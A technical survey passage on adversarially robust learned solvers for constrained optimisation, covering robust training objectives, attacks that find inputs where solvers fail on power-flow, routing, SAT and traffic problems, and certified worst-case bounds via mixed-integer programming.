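# Adversarially robust training and inference for neural networks that solve constrained optimisation problems

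## Learned solvers, their worst-case errors and the robust training objective

A learned solver is a neural network that takes the data of an optimisation problem as input and outputs a proposed solution. People usually build one for speed. A grid operator setting the output of power stations, or a delivery firm planning routes, repeatedly solves the same kind of problem with slightly different data, and a conventional solver typically starts from scratch each time. A network does most of its computing once, in training, and then solves each new case quickly. *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2021) reports speed-ups of up to 228 times over a conventional solver on one power-grid problem, with an added cost below 0.19%.

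Researchers mostly report the accuracy of learned solvers as averages over test cases, but the worst errors can be much larger. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) used neural networks to set the generators of a test grid with 118 nodes and a maximum load of 4,242 megawatts. The largest breach of a generator limit in each unseen test case averaged 8 megawatts. The worst breach among all 100,000 solved cases was 149 megawatts. The researchers also computed the exact worst breach over every pattern of demand in the range used for training, which was 998 megawatts, nearly a quarter of the maximum load. Researchers working on adversarially robust learned solvers try to find the inputs that cause these worst-case errors, prove a limit on the errors, reduce them by training, and handle the bad answers that remain at run time.

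### Problems whose data change

Write θ for the data of the problem and x for the decision. One set of data is an *instance*. The problem is

$$\min_x \; f(x,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x,\theta)\le 0,$$

where f is the cost and g is a list of constraint functions. A decision is *feasible* if no entry of g is positive. The *solution map* x\*(θ) sends each instance to its optimal solution, and a learned solver approximates this map. For convex constraints and a single optimal solution per instance, Zhao and colleagues point out that the map is continuous, so a large enough network can in principle come as close to it as anyone likes. Routing problems have no such smoothness: a small change to one stop can make a quite different tour optimal.

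Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of choosing the cheapest generator settings that meet electricity demand within the limits of the grid. The instance is the demand at each node, which engineers call a bus. The limits cover generator output, voltage and the flow on each line. In the full version, AC-OPF, the physics ties power to products of voltages and to sines and cosines of voltage angles. This makes the problem non-convex and NP-hard: no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. DC-OPF is a linear approximation that fixes the voltage magnitudes, ignores line resistance and assumes small angle differences. With generation p and demand d at each bus, it reads

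$$\min_p\; c^\top p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \textstyle\sum_i p_i=\sum_i d_i,\quad p^{\min}\le p\le p^{\max},\quad |H(p-d)|\le F^{\max},$$

where c holds the generators' prices, H is a fixed matrix that turns net injections into line flows, F holds the line limits, and d plays the part of θ. Operators often fall back on DC-OPF when the full problem takes too long, as Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, note, and accept some inaccuracy in return.

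In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), the instance is a set of stops with the distances between them, and the decision is the shortest closed tour that visits each stop once. It too is NP-hard, but conventional solvers are very good at it. The University of Waterloo's page *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a tour that William Cook and three colleagues proved optimal, in computations that ran from December 2024 to March 2025. A learned solver is therefore worth using only if it is fast. The solver in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) took 34 seconds on a test set of 10,000-stop instances, and its tours were on average 2.05% longer than the reference. The conventional heuristic LKH-3, at its fastest setting, took 5.6 minutes and came within 0.085% of the reference. An older learned solver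 in the same comparison, trained on 1,000 stops and tested on 10,000, returned tours about 25% too long.

### Four kinds of network

A *direct predictor* maps the instance to a full solution in one pass. The *Tutorial on amortized optimization (2022)* calls this design "fully amortised" because the network does the whole computation without evaluating the objective function at inference time. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections (2026)* has the typical aims of a low objective value, satisfied constraints and fast inference. Some systems use the prediction only as a starting point for a few steps of a conventional algorithm.

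Networks for routing often build the answer step by step. *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that reads the instance and the partial tour, assigns a probability to every valid next stop, and picks one. Training rewards short tours. Since the network can choose only valid stops, a finished tour always satisfies the constraints and can fail only by being too long. Davidovitch and colleagues' network instead scores all possible links between stops, and a separate decoder assembles the tour from the scores.

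In an *unrolled solver*, each iteration of a classical algorithm becomes a part of a neural network, with some of its parameters learned (*HUANet*, 2026). *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (Hadou and Ribeiro, 2026) unrolls dual ascent. This method gives each constraint a multiplier λ, finds the x that minimises f(x, θ) + λᵀg(x, θ), increases the multiplier of every constraint that this x violates, and repeats. Hadou and Ribeiro train one network to find x for given multipliers and another to update the multipliers.

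The remaining kind contains an *optimisation layer*, a layer whose output is the solution of an optimisation problem. A common use is projection, in which the layer takes the network's raw answer and returns the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. This ensures feasibility when the constraints are convex, but Zhao and colleagues object to it because it requires solving an optimisation problem at every call.

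### Measuring a bad answer

For a proposed solution x̂, the *constraint violation* and the *optimality gap* are

$$v(\hat x,\theta)=\max_j\,\max\{g_j(\hat x,\theta),\,0\},\qquad \text{gap}(\hat x,\theta)=\frac{f(\hat x,\theta)-f(x^*(\theta),\theta)}{|f(x^*(\theta),\theta)|}.$$

The violation is zero exactly when the answer is feasible. Published tables usually report a less strict measure than the worst-case violation. For example, Liu and colleagues take the largest violation within each test instance and then average over instances.

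The gap can be negative, so it needs careful interpretation. In OPF, a negative gap often means that the solution costs less because it violates a limit. Liu and colleagues found that plain linear regression on a 300-bus DC grid had an average cost gap of −0.003%, yet its solutions violated network limits. In the average, costs that are too low on some instances cancel costs that are too high on others, and misallocating power among generators can overload a line without changing the total cost much. In routing, a negative gap can instead reflect a better solution. Davidovitch and colleagues report a gap of −0.096% on delivery problems with 10,000 customers because their routes were valid and shorter than the reference routes. The reference is not always the optimum in AC-OPF either. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes (2026)* uses the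 cost found by a conventional solver, which may stop short of the global minimum.

### Average loss and worst loss

Let ℓ(w, θ) be the loss of a network with weights w on instance θ. It may be the squared distance from x\*(θ), the length of a tour, the violation, or a weighted sum. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, describe the usual recipe for AC-OPF, squared prediction error plus a weighted penalty for each kind of broken limit. Ordinary training minimises the average:

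$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell(w,\theta)\big].$$

Penalties push violations down on the sampled instances. They promise nothing about the instances in between, which is why Giraud and colleagues state the requirement differently: the output should be feasible for *every* input in a continuous domain Θ. Robust training moves the objective towards that requirement, in one of two forms:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_{\theta'\in P(\theta)}\ell(w,\theta')\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_w\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\ell(w,\theta).$$

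P(θ) is the *perturbation set*, which contains the altered versions of θ over which the worst case is taken. If P(θ) contains only θ, the left-hand objective is ordinary training. If P(θ) is the whole domain for every θ, the average no longer matters and the left-hand objective becomes the right-hand one. Zhou and colleagues train routing networks on the left-hand form. *Adversarial training* is the practical version of either objective. It repeatedly searches for inputs on which the current network does badly and trains the network on them. The inner search is usually approximate, so it finds a bad input but doesn't prove that no worse one exists.

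A problem small enough to solve by hand shows what is at stake. Minimise x subject to x ≥ θ², with θ uniform on [0, 1]. The solution map is x\*(θ) = θ². Suppose the predictor can only be a straight line a + bθ. Least squares gives

$$b=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\theta,\theta^2)}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}=\frac{1/12}{1/12}=1,\qquad a=\tfrac13-\tfrac12=-\tfrac16,$$

so the fitted line is θ − 1/6. Its root-mean-square error is √(1/180) ≈ 0.075 and its average cost is 1/3, exactly the average cost of the optimal solutions. By both measures it looks fine. But the line runs below the curve θ² for θ under 0.211 and over 0.789, so about 42% of its answers are infeasible. The mean violation is 0.032, and the worst, 1/6 ≈ 0.167, occurs at both ends of the domain and is five times the mean. (Other lines trade these numbers against each other, and the fit that minimises the worst case is not this one.)

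The worst-case shortfall also depends on the perturbation set. At θ = 0.2, the line gives 0.033 but the constraint requires 0.04, a shortfall of 0.007. If θ can change by up to 0.1, the worst case is θ = 0.1, where the line gives −0.067 and the shortfall is 0.077.

With one input, testing the two endpoints is enough to find the fault. Venzke and colleagues also found the worst inputs at the boundary of the domain, but their 118-bus grid has 99 loads that vary independently, and a box in 99 dimensions has 2⁹⁹ corners. Random sampling will practically never land on a given corner. Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*. Their solver looks up the nearest stored solution and refines it with a fixed number of gradient steps. If those steps alone cannot reach a given accuracy, guaranteeing it for all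 θ requires a number of stored solutions that grows exponentially with the dimension of θ. The theorem covers lookup tables with a fixed feasible set and does not directly apply to neural networks, but it suggests why a large test set is weak evidence about a worst case.

### Differences from image classification

Much of the work on adversarial robustness developed around image classifiers, where the attacker alters a few pixels so slightly that the correct label stays the same, and a network that changes its answer is wrong. In optimisation, the correct answer changes with the input. In the example above, the shift from 0.2 to 0.1 lowered the required x from 0.04 to 0.01, and a solver that kept its old answer would have returned a larger x than necessary. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*,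 therefore compare the network's output on the altered instance with the solution of that instance. They also observe that every instance their alterations produce is a valid problem, however far it lies from the original, whereas a heavily altered image becomes meaningless. The size of the perturbation set must therefore depend on a judgement about which instances the solver should handle, rather than on which changes a person would fail to notice.

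*A proposed answer can also be checked.* Anyone with θ and x̂ can compute g and f, whereas no formula can verify a label of "cat". These values show whether x̂ is feasible and give its objective value, but measuring the optimality gap still requires a reference solution or a bound. Some AC-OPF networks output only generator settings, so the user must solve the power-flow equations before testing the remaining limits. Other networks give no solution to check. For example, NeuroSAT, a network for deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, outputs only a yes-or-no vote.

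A learned solver can fail in more ways than a classifier. It can break a constraint, return a solution with a poor objective value, or produce nothing usable. Reported statistics can easily omit the last kind of failure. On Liu and colleagues' 300-bus AC grid, the power-flow calculation that completes the answer converged for only 3.3% of one method's test cases and 37.8% of another's, and the accuracy and violation figures for AC-OPF cover only the cases that converged.

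The word "adversary" is slightly misleading in this field. Zhou and colleagues say that there may be no attacker, and they use the term for a method of generating instances on which the current model does poorly. Geisler and colleagues have another reason to look for such instances. Solving training instances takes a lot of computation, so researchers generate them in ways that tend to produce easy problems and then test on similar ones, which makes the results too optimistic. Searching for hard instances corrects this. Hard instances can also arise from ordinary events. When Liu and colleagues moved a 118-bus AC grid to heavy, congested load, the prediction error of their top-ranked network rose from 0.3% to 87%. The test was especially harsh because the operating limits changed along with the demand, and the network receives only the demand as input. When the limits stayed the same and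 demand only varied more widely, errors and violations in AC-OPF typically doubled.

### Robust solvers and robust optimisation

*Robust optimisation* is an older subject with a confusingly similar name. It deals with decisions that must be made before the problem's data are known and must work whatever the data turn out to be. In the small example, a robust optimiser who must fix x before learning θ chooses x = 1, the smallest value that is safe for every θ in [0, 1]. A robust learned *solver* receives θ as input and should return something close to θ² each time, so the worst case concerns the network's own error.

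The two can meet in one system. Zhou, Drgoňa and Dvorkin (2026), in *L2O-CCG*, use learning to solve two-stage robust problems of the form

$$\min_x\; h_1(x)+\max_{\xi\in U}\;\min_y\; h_2(y),$$

where x is the decision made now, ξ the uncertain data and y the later correction, whose permitted values depend on x and ξ. A learned optimiser searches for the worst ξ, and an exact solver then evaluates the scenario it finds. In tests on heating and cooling a building this ran 10 to 100 times faster than classical methods. The maximum over ξ belongs to the problem and would be there with any solver. Whether the learned search itself has inputs on which it misses the worst scenario is a separate question, and it is the one that the robust training objective addresses.

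## Finding the inputs on which a learned solver fails

An attack uses the same loss as training, but keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the instance to raise the loss. If the solver is differentiable end to end, the software that computes gradients for training can also compute them for the attack.

### Gradient ascent on the instance

The standard attack is projected gradient ascent. In the notation used so far, the update that Zhou and colleagues give is

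$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{P(\theta)}\Big[\theta^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\theta^{(t)}}\,\ell(w,\theta^{(t)})\big)\Big].$$

It works as follows:

1. Start from the ordinary instance θ, or from a randomly altered copy of it.
2. Run the solver, compute the loss, and differentiate the loss with respect to every number in the instance.
3. Move each number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
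4. If the result lies outside the perturbation set P(θ), replace it with the nearest instance inside. This is the projection Π.
5. Repeat, and return the worst instance seen along the way, which need not be the last.

In the earlier example, the straight-line predictor outputs θ − 1/6 and the constraint requires at least θ². The shortfall is θ² − θ + 1/6, and its derivative is 2θ − 1. The search starts at θ = 0.2, may change θ by up to 0.1, and uses steps of 0.04. The derivative is negative throughout this range, so the search increases the shortfall by lowering θ to 0.16, then 0.12, then 0.08. Because 0.08 is outside the range, the projection returns it to 0.10, the worst input in the set.

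The same search can also miss a fault. If it starts at the input 0.4 and can change it by up to 0.2, it could reach the input 0.2, where the predictor breaks the constraint. But the predictor's answers at and near 0.4 are feasible, so the violation and its gradient are both zero there, and the search never moves. Random starting points help, as does ascending the constraint function g itself, which still has a slope where the violation is flat.

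The shortfall in this example depends only on the instance and the prediction. Many losses also depend on the optimal solution, which changes with the instance. The original solution may no longer be correct after an attack modifies the instance, but calling an exact solver at every step can take too much computation. Geisler and colleagues allowed 500 steps in their attacks on NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a logical formula is satisfiable, so finding one bad input could require solving up to 500 NP-hard problems.

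Researchers published three ways around this problem in 2021 and 2022. One limits the attack to changes whose effect on the answer is easy to work out, another limits it to changes that can't make the optimum worse, and the third doesn't use the correct answer.

### Changes with a known answer

Geisler and colleagues (2021) call a perturbation set *sound* if the correct answer to every altered instance is certain, and *efficient* if finding that answer takes no solver. Their attacks on satisfiability (SAT) work on formulas made of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause is a list of literals, meaning variables or their negations, and holds if at least one of its literals is true. Three rules keep the yes-or-no answer the same:

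- In a satisfiable formula with a known solution, the attack may add or remove any literals, as long as every clause keeps one literal that the solution makes true.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, it may remove any literals, as long as no clause becomes empty. Removing a literal only takes away a way of satisfying the clause.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, it may also add, remove or change whole clauses, as long as some group of clauses that is contradictory on its own remains.

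Consider the formula

$$(a\lor b)\land(\lnot a\lor c)\land(\lnot b\lor\lnot c).$$

One solution of (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c) sets a and c to true and b to false. It makes a true in the first clause, c in the second and ¬b in the third, so the attack may delete b from the first clause and ¬c from the third. This leaves (a) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b). The change removes the original formula's other solution, in which only b is true, but the known solution still works, so no solver is needed to confirm that the new formula is satisfiable. The rule forbids deleting a from the first clause because the known solution would then fail. The other solution would still satisfy that altered formula, so the rule excludes some changes that keep the formula satisfiable.

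NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph, with an edge between each clause and each literal in it. An edge is either present or absent, so the attack can't change it by a small amount. Geisler and colleagues let each edge take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. To turn these values back into definite changes, they draw 19 random sets of changes using the values as probabilities, add one set of the changes with the largest values, and keep the set that raises the loss most.

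On satisfiable formulas with 10 to 40 variables, NeuroSAT's accuracy was 79%. A single gradient step, changing at most 5% of the literals, cut it to 26%, and the full attack cut it to below 20%. One random set of changes of the same size lowered accuracy only to 74%. Changing 0.2% of the literals was enough to bring accuracy below 50%.

Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack. Deleting literals from them produced wrong answers in about 30% of cases. This is probably because NeuroSAT predicts "satisfiable" only when it has found a solution, and unsatisfiable formulas have no solutions.

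The altered formulas were hard for the network but not for conventional solvers. Geisler and colleagues ran two, MiniSAT and Glucose, on 100 ordinary and altered formulas with 50 to 100 variables. Both solved the altered unsatisfiable formulas faster than the originals. On satisfiable formulas, MiniSAT's average time rose from 0.10 to 0.14 milliseconds and Glucose's barely changed.

For the travelling salesman problem, the attack adds stops. Let P and Q be neighbours on the optimal tour and Z a new stop. Inserting Z between P and Q gives the new optimal tour if this detour is shorter than the detour through Z between any other pair of stops A and B:

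$$d(P,Z)+d(Z,Q)-d(P,Q)\;<\;d(A,Z)+d(Z,B)-d(A,B).$$

To prove this by contradiction, suppose the new optimal tour visits Z between some other pair, R and S. Removing Z leaves a tour of the old stops, which is at least as long as the old optimum. The new tour is therefore at least as long as the old optimum plus the detour between R and S. But inserting Z between P and Q in the old optimal tour gives a shorter tour, which is a contradiction. For example, take the corners of a unit square and add a stop 0.1 above the middle of the bottom side. The detour from the bottom side is 0.020 and the next smallest, from a diagonal, is 0.125, so the condition holds.

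Geisler and colleagues added up to five such stops to each instance and attacked two networks. The first decides whether a tour within a given length exists, for 20 to 40 stops. When such a tour did exist, the attack produced a wrong answer in most cases. The second network predicts the tour itself, and the attack raised its optimality gap on 20-stop instances above 2%, compared with 2.3% on ordinary instances for a simple rule that repeatedly inserts the farthest stop. This attack maximised the error in the predicted links rather than the gap, because gradients passed poorly through the step that assembles the tour. A more direct search might have found longer tours.

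### Changes that cannot worsen the optimum

Known-answer rules need a differentiable network and a new proof for each problem. *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes both requirements. Its framework, ROCO, never computes the optimum and allows only changes to the input that do not make the optimum worse.

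Write C(θ) for the cost of the solver's answer and C\*(θ) for the optimal cost. If the altered instance θ′ satisfies C\*(θ′) ≤ C\*(θ), then

$$\big[C(\theta')-C^*(\theta')\big]-\big[C(\theta)-C^*(\theta)\big]\;\ge\;C(\theta')-C(\theta).$$

When the solver's cost rises, its gap to the optimum has thus grown by at least as much. The test misses some failures. If a change cuts the optimal cost by 5 and the solver's cost by only 1, the gap grows by 4, but ROCO doesn't count the attack as a success.

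One way to guarantee the condition is to loosen a constraint. In job scheduling, ROCO deletes requirements that one job must finish before another starts, so the old schedule remains valid. Another way is to improve the options available to the solver. In the asymmetric travelling salesman problem, where a leg may have different lengths in each direction, ROCO halves the length of one leg at a time. In maximum coverage, where the task is to choose a limited number of sets whose elements have the greatest total value, ROCO adds elements to sets the solver did not choose.

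The search treats the solver as a black box, so it also works on conventional software. Lu and colleagues tried repeated random changes, beam search (which keeps the best few altered instances at each step), simulated annealing (which sometimes accepts a worse change to escape a dead end) and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, a graph neural network picks which edge of the problem's graph to change, and its reward is the increase in the objective value of the solver's solution. Reinforcement learning usually found the instances on which the solver did worst. The table compares it with making the same number of random changes without any search.

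| Problem | Solver | Random changes | Reinforcement-learning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling 50 jobs (finish time) | Tetris, a packing heuristic | +4.3% | +14.2% |
| Asymmetric routing, 100 stops (tour length) | Nearest neighbour | −0.2% | +5.0% |
| | MatNet, a learned solver | −0.3% | +2.0% |
| | LKH-3 | −0.3% | +0.6% |
| Maximum coverage, 150 sets (value covered) | CBC, open-source | −3.1% | −28.4% |
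| | SCIP, open-source | +0.2% | −3.7% |
| | Gurobi, commercial | 0.0% | −1.5% |

Conventional solvers also have bad inputs, at least when time is short. CBC, SCIP and Gurobi had one second per instance here. The learned solver's tours grew about three times as much as LKH-3's, but much less than those of the crude nearest-neighbour rule. Gurobi lost between 1.1% and 1.5% on this coverage problem at the three sizes tested; the abstract's headline loss of over 20% for Gurobi does not describe this problem. On some instances of a harder variant, Gurobi found no feasible solution within the time limit. The test sets were small, with 10 instances for scheduling and 20 for the other two problems in the table. Newer work uses ROCO as a baseline, including *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which attacks solvers with several objectives.

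### Attacks that need no correct answer

A routing network that assigns probabilities to tours allows a more direct attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Solve Travelling Salesman Problem with Hardness-Adaptive Curriculum*, move the stops so that the network's own tours become longer relative to those of a slightly better network. The better network is a copy of the solver after a few more training steps. If C is the solver's expected tour length and C′ the copy's, they define hardness as

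$$H(\theta)=\frac{C(\theta)-C'(\theta)}{C'(\theta)}\;\le\;\frac{C(\theta)-C^*(\theta)}{C^*(\theta)}.$$

The inequality holds because no network can find a solution better than the optimum. Hardness is therefore a lower bound on the true optimality gap, and computing it does not require an exact solver.

Listing every possible tour π to find the gradient of H is impossible, but sampling a few gives an unbiased estimate. With p(π | θ) for the probability that the network produces π, and C′ held constant,

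$$\nabla_\theta H=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\left[\frac{C(\pi,\theta)}{C'(\theta)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\pi\mid\theta)+\frac{\nabla_\theta C(\pi,\theta)}{C'(\theta)}\right].$$

The first term moves the stops so that the network becomes more likely to choose long tours. It is the gradient of the tour's log-probability, weighted by the tour's cost. Reinforcement learning uses the same quantity to make long tours less likely. The second term lengthens the tours themselves. Enlarging the whole map would also increase this term without making the problem harder, so Zhang and colleagues rescale the stops to fit a unit square after each step. Holding C′ constant is an approximation, because moving a stop also changes the length of the better tour.

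A network trained on instances of 50 stops scattered uniformly over the square had an average gap of 1.70% on uniform instances and 12.36% on attacked ones. The gap grew with the attack's step size, from 2.9% at a step size of 1 to 14.7% at a step size of 10.

In their paper, drawing the stops in a few tight clusters, without using gradients, raised the same kind of network's gap to 20.0%, more than the attack did. Li, Bae and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem*. The attack takes one gradient step from a uniform instance, and in their runs the median change to a coordinate was only 0.023 on a square of side 1. The attacked instances are therefore still nearly uniform, while the instances on which the network fails worst are much further from uniform.

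### Paying for the correct answer

Newer attacks can search further because they compute exact solutions, but only sparingly. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, built LENS, a reinforcement-learning search that only needs to run a solver and score its answers. One of their targets was LMTE, which uses a large language model to divide internet traffic among the paths of a network. Each instance specifies the demand between each pair of locations. LENS edits several demands at a time and projects the result back into the permitted set. Its reward is how much more traffic the optimal solution carries than LMTE's solution.

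Plain reinforcement learning found the rough pattern of a bad input but not its exact values, so LENS works in stages. After an initial search, it replaces each demand in turn with several alternatives and records how far the gap falls on average. It then holds fixed the demands whose replacement lowers the gap most and resumes the search over the others. To save computation, it measures the gap only every few edits and starts the exact solver from the solution of a similar instance. On LMTE, measuring at every fourth edit made the search 2.8 times faster, but the gap it found was 13% smaller.

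LMTE and Teal were both more than 99.5% accurate on held-out demands. LENS found demands for which LMTE carried less traffic than the optimal solution, with a gap equal to 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. For Teal, the gap was 64.7%. Teal runs a repair algorithm after its graph neural network, but this did not prevent very poor answers.

There is some evidence that LENS gets close to the true worst case. Demand pinning is a traffic heuristic that sends small demands along their shortest paths and optimises the rest. An older tool can compute its provably worst gap from a mathematical description of the heuristic. LENS reached the same gap without that description, but more slowly. Nobody has such a description of LMTE, so its worst gap could be larger than the one LENS found.

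### When an optimiser searches through a surrogate

All these attacks are deliberate. A neural network can also meet its worst inputs because someone is trying to get good results from it. Engineers often replace a slow simulation with a trained surrogate Φ and then look for the design x that solves

$$\max_x\; h(\Phi(x))\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(\Phi(x))\le 0,$$

where h scores the surrogate's output and c holds the constraints. Bouchet and Vidal (2025), in *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, solve this problem with software written for attacking image classifiers.

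Bouchet and Vidal's method computes u = ∇h(Φ(x)), the direction in which the surrogate's output would have to move to improve the score. It then uses the attack software to search for a small change d to the design such that Φ(x + d) − Φ(x) points along u. If the new design is feasible and scores better, the method accepts it and allows a larger change next time. Otherwise it tries a smaller one. Bouchet and Vidal prove that, for a suitable loss and a small enough change, any such successful attack improves the score. Without constraints, an ordinary gradient step counts as such an attack, so an optimiser and an attacker can be running the same computation.

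This matters because the optimiser evaluates designs using only the surrogate. It moves towards designs where h(Φ(x)) is high, whether the real system performs well there or the surrogate overestimates its performance. For example, suppose a planner can choose θ anywhere between 0 and 1, earns 0.9θ, and pays the required x. The true profit is 0.9θ − θ², which peaks at about 0.20 when θ = 0.45. If the straight-line predictor θ − 1/6 replaces θ², the predicted profit is 1/6 − 0.1θ, so the planner chooses θ = 0. The predicted profit there is about 0.167, but the true profit is zero. The planner has chosen a point where the surrogate's error is largest, even though its average error over the interval is zero.

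Bouchet and Vidal illustrate a standard attack by changing a photograph of a Samoyed dog by at most 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which made the network almost certain that it showed a crane. In their optimisation tests, the attack steps were unreliable alone. Combined with a direct search that tries points around the current design, they outperformed the alternatives on two of three problems. On the third, direct search alone took less time, though it used more passes through the network. Bouchet and Vidal scored each design by the surrogate's output, so these comparisons measure how well the method optimises the surrogate. The designs would need to be checked against the original simulation to tell whether they are any good.

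### Do such inputs occur in practice?

Geisler and colleagues defend deliberate attacks against the objection that nobody will ever submit these instances. They argue that every altered instance is a valid problem, so a wrong answer to it is a real error. They add that the distribution of real problems is usually unknown and differs between applications, and that a general-purpose solver should cope with all of them. This establishes that the failures are genuine but not how often they would happen, which matters because a user has good reason to treat a failure on one instance in ten differently from a failure on one in a million.

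Their experiments suggest that random noise rarely produces such bad inputs. They drew random changes to satisfiable formulas until one raised NeuroSAT's loss as much as the attack had. With 5% of the literals changed, this took 9,532 draws on average, and they stopped counting at 20,000. But real instances differ from training data in structured ways rather than by random noise, and a network may handle a whole class of them badly.

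Li and colleagues found such a class in routing. They drew sets of 50 stops from TSPLib, a standard collection of real-world instances, which let them test unfamiliar layouts without also changing the number of stops. They tested a network trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, which uses attacked instances, on these sets without attacking them. The network's four worst cases all had clusters of stops separated by large empty areas. Some of its tours there crossed themselves, which is an elementary mistake because uncrossing a tour always shortens it.

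For network traffic, the size of the worst gap depends on which demands count as realistic. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their search with neither individual demands nor total demand allowed to exceed the largest in the training data. The gap fell from 57.5% to 15.4% for LMTE and from 64.7% to 9.4% for Teal. Most of the gap therefore came from demands outside the range the networks had seen, but a solver with 99.5% test accuracy still failed badly within that range. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (2023), an earlier study of conventional heuristics, found that limiting the search to realistic demands, which were sparser and more local, lowered the worst gaps by less than 1%.

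Limits like these exclude some impossible inputs but don't show how likely the remaining ones are. Demands can satisfy both of Alizadeh and colleagues' limits and still form a pattern that no real network would carry. Estimating the failure rate would require a record of the instances a solver receives in use. Even that record would give a poor estimate for a surrogate inside an optimiser, because the optimiser selects the surrogate's inputs and can return to the same rare error every time it runs.

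## Computing guaranteed bounds on the worst case

A search for bad inputs can underestimate the worst case but never overestimate it. An upper limit requires an argument that covers every instance in the domain Θ, including the ones nobody tried. The two kinds of number enclose the true worst case:

$$\text{largest violation found}\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta} v(\hat x(\theta),\theta)\;\le\;\text{certified bound}.$$

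When the lower and upper bounds agree, both equal the worst case. Such bounds can be proved because a trained network is a fixed formula. The networks in this section alternate weighted sums with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max{z, 0}, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

### Writing the network as constraints

Take one neuron whose input z lies somewhere between l < 0 and u > 0, and call its output a. Introduce a binary variable b, equal to 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and require

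$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le u\,b,\qquad a\le z-l\,(1-b).$$

If b = 1, the last inequality becomes a ≤ z. Combined with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, which a ≥ 0 allows only when z ≥ 0. If b = 0, the inequalities a ≤ ub and a ≥ 0 give a = 0, which a ≥ z allows only when z ≤ 0. The four inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. Engineers call u and l "big-M" constants because their magnitudes must be large enough that an inequality has no effect when it should not apply.

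With these constraints for every neuron, and the weighted sums as equations, finding the worst case is itself an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\theta,\,a,\,b,\,\nu}\;\nu\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\Theta,\quad \hat x=\text{network}(\theta),\quad \nu=\max_j\,\max\{g_j(\hat x,\theta),0\}.$$

In DC-OPF, the limits are linear in demand and generation, and a few more binary variables select the largest violation. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which commercial solvers such as Gurobi can handle.

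The solver first lets every b take fractional values between 0 and 1. This gives an easy linear program whose answer is an upper limit on the violation. The solver then picks a neuron, solves one version of the problem with the neuron on and another with it off, and keeps splitting. It drops any branch whose upper limit is below a violation it has already found. If this method, called *branch and bound*, runs to the end, it returns the exact worst case and the instance that causes it. If time runs out, the upper limit still holds.

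If n neurons could each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, so most of the practical work goes into reducing n and narrowing the ranges [l, u]. Venzke and colleagues used networks with three layers of 50 neurons, which require 150 binaries. They set 80% of the weights to zero during training and computed narrower ranges by minimising and maximising each neuron separately. They also removed 56% of the binaries because the corresponding neurons were always on or always off in the training and test data.

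That last shortcut weakens the guarantee. A neuron whose status never changes across 100,000 samples could still switch at an input between them. Fixing its status removes such inputs from the search, so the computed maximum could be too low. Fixing a neuron is safe only if its range [l, u] rules out switching.

### Sampled and certified worst cases in DC-OPF

Venzke and colleagues bounded the violation of generator and line limits; the distance between a generator's predicted and optimal settings, as a share of its range; and the excess cost, as a share of the cost at full load. The distance and the excess cost depend on the optimal solution, so the program must also include that solution. Because DC-OPF is linear, its optimal solutions are exactly those that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a list of equations and inequalities that link a solution to the multipliers of its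 constraints. Some of these conditions require the product of two quantities to be zero, and each such product needs another binary variable.

Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Each pair in the table gives the largest value in 100,000 solved cases, followed by the certified worst case, both averaged over five networks.

| Grid | Loads | Generator violation (MW) | Line violation (MW) | Distance to optimum (%) | Excess cost (%) |
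|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 3 | 2.5 / 2.8 | 1.8 / 1.9 | 1.2 / 1.4 | 3.3 / 3.8 |
| 39 buses | 21 | 51.9 / 270.6 | 37.2 / 120.0 | 6.2 / 64.4 | 0.6 / 3.1 |
| 57 buses | 42 | 4.2 / 23.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 18.6 | 0.2 / 1.8 |
| 118 buses | 99 | 149.4 / 997.8 | 15.6 / 510.8 | 35.0 / 265.7 | 0.2 / 1.6 |
| 300 buses | 199 | 474.5 / 3,658.5 | 692.7 / 3,449.3 | unsolved | unsolved |

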